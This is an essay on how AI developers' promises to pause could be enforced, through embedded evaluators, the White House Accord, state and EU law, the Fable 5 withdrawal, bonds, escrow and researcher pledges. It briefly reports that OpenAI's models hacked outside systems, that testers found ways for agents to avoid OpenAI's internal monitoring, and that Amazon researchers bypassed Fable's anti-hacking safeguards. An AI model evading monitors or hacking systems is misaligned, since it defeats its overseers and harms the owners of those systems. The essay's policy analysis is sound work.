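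Nobody has settled who should pay for this work. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR has traditionally relied on donations and declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing. By contrast, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with developers and in customers' confidence that the models are safe.

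Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily and could withdraw it, as it withdrew its promise to pause. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules that govern financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

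Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors have more power than the evaluators, because a bank cannot send them home and they can back their criticism with legal orders. Even these powers may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough.

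### What METR has published

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year when its staff began working inside the company. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

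This is weak reassurance, since it will fade as the models improve. METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was worse than the public evidence suggested.

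Anthropic was free to ignore METR's review. The criticism may have contributed to the company's decision, announced on 30 November, to delay pretraining its next model, partly to improve alignment. But the review is better evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on for access, which Gyges doubted, than that it can constrain one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the development that Amodei's 14-day wait is meant to slow. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of the assessment.

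But METR also reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders who haven't seen the evidence cannot judge which is right. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. A second evaluator with the same access could reduce the trust required without revealing the evidence to competitors.

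OpenAI has given outside evaluators temporary access. METR reported in October that two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The test was useful, but a developer can prepare more easily for a visit on an agreed date than for evaluators who are always present.

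### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord asks companies that train and release frontier models to set up four layers of control:

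1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

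None of the layers has explicit power to stop a release. The auditor assesses the controls, not whether a model is safe enough to release. The board committee comes closest, because it must see problems fixed and so could insist on a delay, but the accord does not require companies to give it that authority. OpenAI's safety committee already had more power under the agreement with California and Delaware.

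The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

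On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people doing part of what the second layer requires, but it had no arrangement that made executives act on their warnings.

The accord acknowledges that governments may eventually turn its measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Those standards could be its most useful contribution. Currently, no standard specifies what an evaluator should see or report, so almost any contract with an auditor would satisfy the third layer.

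### Fines in the states, recalls in Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes companies' own safety promises partly enforceable. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models above a set size must publish a safety framework and follow it. If the developer breaks the framework or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who report dangers.

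The company can still rewrite the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore drop a promise to pause easily and lawfully, provided that it amends the promise before breaking it. The law does make it riskier to leave the promise in the framework and ignore it.

The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million per violation. Investors valued Anthropic at about a million times that, $965 billion, in May 2026. A $1 million fine, even if it were certain, would not deter a developer that stood to gain $10 million by carrying on, so the law depends on the embarrassment of a lawsuit.

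New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and works similarly, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been much closer to a halt rule. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition. Both state laws may also be vulnerable to federal action. The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws, according to the summary of *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, but the proposal had not become law when AGORA collected it in July.

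The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, which include those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds serious grounds for concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

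Under the Act, the Commission may discuss its concerns with a developer before ordering anything. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The developer could then no longer release itself from the commitment by publishing a new policy.

The EU's power mainly covers models on its own market. An EU order could withdraw a model from European customers, but it would not stop an American company from training the next one or using it for research in California. A developer might also respond by releasing its riskiest models everywhere except Europe. Losing such a large market would be expensive, but a model that can attack computer networks would still endanger Europe if it were released elsewhere.

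### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The United States had no comparable law in June 2026, but its government got a model withdrawn within hours. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass some of Fable's protections against use for hacking, and the government learned of their report.

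At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and cited national security authorities. The letter imposed the ban through export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

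Anthropic cut off all its users from the models because it could not reliably check their nationality immediately. The government had not formally ordered it to withdraw the models from everyone, and the letter did not prohibit Anthropic from training new models.

The two sides disagree about what led to the order. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accuses the company of not taking the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic says that officials had asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes without giving any details, and that it never refused to fix anything.

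They also disagree about the danger. Officials told Fox Business that the bypass unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws that Fable had found as minor and already known. The company later tested eight other models, including three from competitors, and reported that all could produce the one working demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. If so, the order was probably a false trigger, because it removed one model while leaving others with the same ability on sale. But most of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own.

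On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic says government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were very strong.

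Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and staff for joint research. According to Cybersecurity News, the Commerce Department cited such promises when it lifted the controls, and reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep its promises. This made part of Anthropic's voluntary cooperation a condition for selling its product. It is a stronger commitment device than anything the company has imposed on itself, but some of the terms are private and the government can change its mind about what satisfies them.

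Anthropic's statement accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that the letter gave no specific evidence and that the standard, if applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases. The complaint about evidence is stronger, because without a published trigger, neither Anthropic nor its competitors could know what would prompt the next order or what would end it.

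The political background made the order harder to trust. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government's ability to switch off its models threatened those plans. But the administration also restrained OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers that same month at the government's request, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports. Anthropic had reportedly resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which could explain its harsher treatment without any political motive.

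### An agency that could ground a model

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a more orderly version of this power, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground aircraft. If a model was trained with more than a set amount of computing, qualified outsiders would have to test it for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted the law to confine the power to those four dangers and to protect companies against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

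The FAA is a mixed precedent because it had the evidence and authority to ground the Boeing 737 MAX but hesitated to act against a major manufacturer. After one of the aircraft crashed in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

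Part of the explanation is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without corruption. The FAA, for example, lacked the staff to certify every part of an aircraft, so it let Boeing employees do much of the work. A congressional investigation found that some of these employees knew of problems and did not report them.

AI has an even smaller pool of qualified people, many of whom have worked for a developer or could earn far more by joining one. An agency that hired only people without such ties might not understand the systems it was evaluating. Agencies could reduce conflicts of interest by paying competitive salaries and barring evaluators from joining a company for a few years after assessing it, though the bar would make recruitment harder. Funding evaluators through a levy on all developers would also help, because no company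 could then reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

A law could also guarantee evaluators' access, so that a developer that disliked their findings could no longer remove them. In November Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation. Even with guaranteed access, evaluators would depend on employees to explain what they were seeing, so the law would need to punish companies that misled evaluators.

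Political misuse is the hardest danger to remove, because a government that can stop a reckless company can also punish a disobedient one. Political misuse also makes justified halts less credible. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and an agency halts 90% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones. Two thirds of its halts are justified. If it halts another 10% of the safe models for political reasons, the justified share falls to 40%. Employees, customers and courts would have good reason to doubt any particular order, including a justified one.

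The Commerce Secretary serves at the president's pleasure, so an order from him will always invite that suspicion. One remedy would be to let the government suspend a release immediately, but only for a short period, say 14 days. The suspension would then lapse unless a panel confirmed it after hearing from the company and from evaluators with their own access to the model. The president could not dismiss the panel's members at will. American courts might object to a panel so independent of the president, much as they objected to the Comptroller General's role in the budget cuts of the 1980s. Congress could instead give the final decision to judges, who are independent enough but would need the evaluators to explain the evidence.

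## Bonds, deposits and pledges held in escrow

With escrow, a developer hands something valuable to a third party in advance. The third party then needs little power over the developer, because it already holds the stake. A government that wants to halt a developer, by contrast, has to act at the moment a halt is needed, when officials may hesitate or have motives of their own.

A developer can deposit money, or something it needs in order to continue, such as a cryptographic key. Its employees can deposit signed pledges that take effect only if enough colleagues sign.

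| What is in escrow | Who holds it | What releases it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or shares | A bank, trustee or insurer | The developer recovers it by halting, and forfeits it by carrying on | An arbitrator who gains nothing from either result |
| Keys or other assets | A custodian, or tamper-resistant hardware | A finding that work may continue | An evaluator, or the hardware under rules fixed earlier |
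| Signed pledges | A trusted organisation | Enough signatures | Nobody, since the holder only counts |

### The size of a bond

Suppose OpenAI posted a bond and promised to pause for six months if a stated trigger occurred. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter. If a pause cost a tenth of two quarters' revenue at that rate, OpenAI would gain $2 billion (B) by breaking its promise. With a 50% chance of enforcement (p), the bond (F) would have to exceed $4 billion for the expected loss to outweigh that gain (pF > B).

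Lost revenue is probably the smaller part of the cost of a pause. A company that pauses training can still sell its existing models, and it saves money on computing, but it may lose its lead. The OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% was worth close to $200 billion in September, which implies that the whole company was worth about $770 billion. The table shows what happens if falling behind also costs OpenAI 1% or 10% of that value.

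| What the pause costs | B | Bond needed if p = 0.5 | Bond needed if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of two quarters' revenue | $2 billion | $4 billion | $2.2 billion |
| The same, plus 1% of the company's value | $9.7 billion | $19 billion | $11 billion |
| The same, plus 10% of the company's value | $79 billion | $158 billion | $88 billion |

A bond of $158 billion would equal almost four years of OpenAI's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in that quarter. Even if OpenAI could raise the money, leaving it idle would cost $15.8 billion a year, assuming investors expect 10 percentage points more than a safe deposit earns. A clear trigger and a reliable judge matter a great deal, because raising the chance of enforcement from 50% to 90% reduces the necessary bond by 44%.

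Deciding whether a developer had forfeited its bond would be hard. When OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, it stopped some training runs and continued others. An arbitrator holding a bond would have had to decide whether that counted as a pause, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. A developer could also describe a new training run as safety research, or tie up the bond in court for years.

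A bond that is large enough to deter a company today may be too small once the company has more to gain from continuing development. Patell and Guest call this problem the power shift. Pledging shares partly solves it, because their value rises with the company's. If continuing accounts for a tenth of the company's future value and the chance of enforcement is 50%, the owners must pledge more than a fifth of the company for the pledge to deter them, whatever the company turns out to be worth.

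But somebody has to receive the forfeited shares and would then profit from the company's success. Even a critic of AI development might start to hope the company would break its promise. Cash has a milder version of this problem, because a government that keeps the money has a reason to find a breach, and a rival that would receive it has a reason to allege one. In the Philippine smoking experiment, the forfeited deposits went to charity, which had no part in judging the urine tests.

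### Keys and model weights

Businesses that depend on a supplier's software sometimes ask the supplier to leave the source code with a third party, which releases it if the supplier fails or stops maintaining the program. Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, questioned whether this achieves anything. The customer needs only a copy of the code, but depositing a copy of a model's weights would not restrain a developer, which could keep using its own. A custodian would have to hold something the developer cannot do without, such as part of the key that decrypts the weights, and inspectors would have to check for other copies.

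Chips could replace the custodian. Under a scheme in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), developers would commit their chips to a set of rules for a fixed period and could not revoke the commitment themselves. The chips could prove to other developers that they were bound by the rules, so each developer could make its commitment conditional on the others'. Developers could also promise to renew early. If they had to renew six-month commitments three months before expiry, a developer that planned to leave would give its rivals three months' warning by not renewing.

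No AI developer is known to have staked money, shares or model weights on a promise to pause, and there are few proposals to do so. Patell and Guest discuss escrow for states rather than companies, and class it among particularly speculative mechanisms, partly because these depend on technologies that do not yet exist.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. An AI developer makes regular payments to investors, who put up the collateral and lose some or all of it if a defined AI catastrophe occurs. Investors might charge a reckless developer more, but the developer would forfeit nothing by breaking a promise to pause. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents running companies could commit not to build systems beyond a certain capability without safeguards, as long as others did the same. A user could evade some of these commitments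 by shutting the agent down.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Coal mining has used bonds for much longer. A 1977 US law requires mining companies to restore the land they disturb. Before they start, they must provide a guarantee that would pay for the work if they failed to do it. Regulators held about $10.2 billion in guarantees in 2017, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018). Surety bonds, under which another company promises to pay, made up 76% of the total, and cash and other collateral made up 12%. The remaining 12% were self-bonds, which are promises by coal companies to pay from their own funds.

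Companies forfeited more than 450 guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the cleanup in about 52% of cases and fell short in 22%. Regulators did not yet know the result in the rest. Among the cases with a known result, about 70% of guarantees were large enough. These percentages exclude state bond pools, in which companies may post less than the full cleanup cost and pay fees into a common fund.

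Some of the shortfalls come from how regulators calculate the bond. They are not allowed to approve a mine they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the initial bond never includes the cost of treating it. If pollution appears late in the mine's life, the company may be unable to pay more. A developer and the holder of its bond would have a similar problem, because they would have to set the amount before anyone knew how valuable the forbidden model would be.

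Self-bonds fail when the company runs out of money, which is the situation they are meant for. Three of the largest American coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with about $2 billion in self-bonds. In 2015 Wyoming ordered an operator that no longer qualified for self-bonding to replace a $411 million self-bond, but the operator went bankrupt without doing so. Federal rules required it to find another guarantee or stop mining, but Wyoming let it continue without a valid bond, reasoning that a company with income was more likely to restore the land. In return, the state obtained a priority claim to $61 million if the company was liquidated.

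The operator replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order, so Wyoming's decision may have been sensible. But the decision also shows how a company's risk of failure can put pressure on the holder of its bond. Savage (2022), an environmental campaigner, told Congress that regulators are reluctant to use all their powers for fear of making coal companies insolvent. The holder of an AI developer's bond might hesitate for the same reason, especially if the company's staff were the people best able to make its models safe.

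GAO recommended in 2018 that Congress abolish self-bonding, and reported in February 2026 that Congress had not done so. Virginia banned the practice in 2014 but still accepts older self-bonds from A&G Coal, according to Virginia Conservation Network's *Reclaiming Coal Mines*. A senior A&G official said in November 2025 that the company was $41 million in debt. A published promise to pause is even weaker than a self-bond, because a self-bond at least specifies a sum that the company will owe.

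Bond pools spread risk, but one large failure can exhaust them. DeSmog's *Exposed* (2020) reports that West Virginia's regulators told a court that the collapse of a single operator, ERP, could overwhelm the state's main cleanup fund, which had held $61.6 million the year before. A proposal published by Lawfare would similarly make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that exceed what the responsible company can pay. This would give the companies a reason to monitor one another, but a catastrophe that ruined one developer might also cost more than the others could pay.

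### Nuclear decommissioning funds

American nuclear operators have done better, largely because they build up trust funds while their reactors are earning money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026) puts the funds for the 94 operating reactors at about $84 billion at the end of 2024 and finds no shortfalls. The commission acknowledges that the minimum it requires is not the actual cost of decommissioning, but expects that minimum to provide most of the money.

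The finding of no shortfalls also depends on future investment returns. For Beaver Valley Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* projects that the fund will hold $415 million when the reactor closes in 2036, against an estimated decommissioning cost of $921 million. Operators can take up to 60 years to decommission a reactor, and the NRC counts what the fund may earn during that time. At 2% a year above inflation, $415 million would take about 40 years to grow to $921 million, even if the operator spent none of it.

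The investment consultancy Callan calculates that American decommissioning funds covered almost 100% of estimated costs in 2024, up from 82.5% in 2022. Most of the improvement came from rising share prices, so a fall in the market could undo it. Spending also tends to exceed estimates. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that it did so in 49 of 62 annual reports from plants in decommissioning. Theft or misuse has been a much smaller problem. In 2023 and 2024, NRC inspectors identified four cases in which companies spent trust money on other things, totalling $266,000.

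British taxpayers have had to contribute to the fund for decommissioning nuclear power stations. *The decommissioning of the AGR nuclear power stations* (National Audit Office, 2022) gives the cost of decommissioning eight stations as £23.5 billion and the value of the fund in March 2021 as £14.8 billion. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the fund can grow before most of the bills are due. But the government had already added £5.1 billion in 2020, and the National Audit Office expected it to have to add more.

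The table compares these funds with trusts that pay to treat polluted water from old mines. The figures for the trusts come from Pennsylvania's environmental regulator (Pennsylvania DEP, 2026).

| Fund | Held | Estimated cost or target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear funds, 2024 | $100 billion | Just over $100 billion | Almost 100% |
| British nuclear fund, March 2021 | £14.8 billion | £23.5 billion | 63% |
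| Pennsylvania mine trusts, fully funded, January 2026 | $349.2 million | $271.3 million | 129% |
| Pennsylvania mine trusts, partly funded, January 2026 | $55.7 million | $129 million | 43% |

Pennsylvania's trusts together hold slightly more than their combined target, but seven of them have less than half of what they need, and a surplus in one company's trust does not pay for cleaning up another company's mine.

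A bond meant to halt development must be large enough to deter the developer. If it is only 80% of that size, it may achieve nothing, because the developer will forfeit it and carry on, and the holder cannot use the money to untrain the model. A cleanup bond is different because the holder can spend it on the cleanup, so a bond that covers 80% of the cost still pays for most of the work.

### When a penalty becomes a price

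Even a substantial penalty can weaken a promise if people start to treat it as a fee. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described an experiment in which six of ten Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Apparently, parents had felt some obligation to be punctual until the fine led them to see extra time as something they could buy.

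A company's directors might treat a $4 billion bond in the same way, particularly if the money went to a good cause. They could tell critics that the company had paid what it agreed to pay. The experiment suggests that a bond should not replace the underlying promise, though it does not show that large bonds would backfire, because a day-care fine is tiny by comparison.

Under American coal law, a company that forfeits its bond is still responsible for restoring the land. A developer's bond could work similarly if the developer forfeited part of it for each week of continued work. A $4 billion bond spread over 26 weeks comes to about $154 million a week. If the developer lost the whole sum on the first day, it would have no financial reason to stop on the second. Weekly charges would also limit the cost of a false trigger, because the developer would keep the rest of the bond once the arbitrator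 corrected the mistake.

### Pledges that take effect together

Few employees could post a meaningful bond, but they can withhold their work. A researcher who stops alone may lose their job without slowing development. An assurance contract addresses this by binding each signatory only if enough others sign, much as a crowdfunding site charges backers only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose a researcher values a joint halt at 10, would lose 4 by taking part, and thinks there is a 30% chance that enough colleagues will join. Walking out without a contract is worth 0.3 × 10 − 4, or −1, because the researcher loses the 4 even if nobody follows. An assurance contract takes effect only if enough colleagues join, so signing one is worth 0.3 × (10 − 4), or 1.8.

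The researcher may still prefer to let others sign. Signing changes the outcome only if the pledge would otherwise fall exactly one signature short. If the chance of that is 5%, signing adds an expected benefit of 0.5 (0.05 × 10) and an expected loss of 1.2 (0.3 × 4). A higher threshold can make each signature matter more, but it also lets a smaller group block the halt. Some researchers would sign out of conviction regardless of this calculation.

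Potential signatories may also fear that their employer will find out. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed a solution to a similar problem among victims of harassment, who may not want to be the first to complain. Each person would deposit an allegation with an intermediary, who would forward it only after receiving enough allegations against the same individual. They also considered escrows for workplace dating, which would disclose one person's interest only if the other shared it.

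### The researchers' conditional pledge

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, applies both ideas to AI. If at least N employees at every frontier company signed the pledge, each signatory would "walk away from" their "work on AI model advancement" for at least K months. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The post does not specify N or K.

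A secure website would verify where signatories worked and keep their names secret until every company reached the threshold. Until then, it would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the company, so researchers could see when a halt was close and prepare for it. The author also thought that a visible willingness to make sacrifices would influence governments more than another open letter, and that a lack of signatures would be useful evidence against letting the industry regulate itself.

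The author suggested surveying employees before building the website, to find out which version they would sign and what was stopping them. The post reports no survey results, and the author was not in a position to lead the project. A survey would probably need an ethics review from a university or similar partner, because participants could be risking their jobs.

The pledge would need support at seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching the threshold, the chance that all seven did would be 0.8⁷, or 21%. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise the chance to 33%, but those companies could then continue while the others stopped.

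Verification is the main practical obstacle. The website must confirm where people work without alerting their employers, and the author knew of no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. If the list leaked, signatories would face the consequences of signing without getting the halt. People would also need a way to withdraw, such as when they changed jobs.

Employees who walked out could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might attract government attention. American labour law protects many employees who stop work together over their own pay and conditions, but it may not protect a walkout over danger to the public. The pledge is not an enforceable contract, so once the names were public, a signatory who kept working would mainly risk the contempt of colleagues.

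OpenAI staff jointly threatened to leave in 2023, but they had job offers from Microsoft, whereas the pledge provides its signatories no income. The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 letter to the US government, warned that the world lacks the tools to slow development deliberately (Fortune, 2026). One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter shows that many researchers will express concern under their own names, but it did not require them to stop work, so it provides little evidence of how many would.

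A reader of the May proposal questioned whether a walkout would slow development much if progress depends more on computing than on researchers. The author replied that companies still needed their researchers, but conceded that researchers might soon lose the ability to have a major impact. As AI takes over more of the research, a walkout will delay less of it. A pledge that takes years to reach its threshold of signatures could therefore trigger a walkout too late to slow development much.
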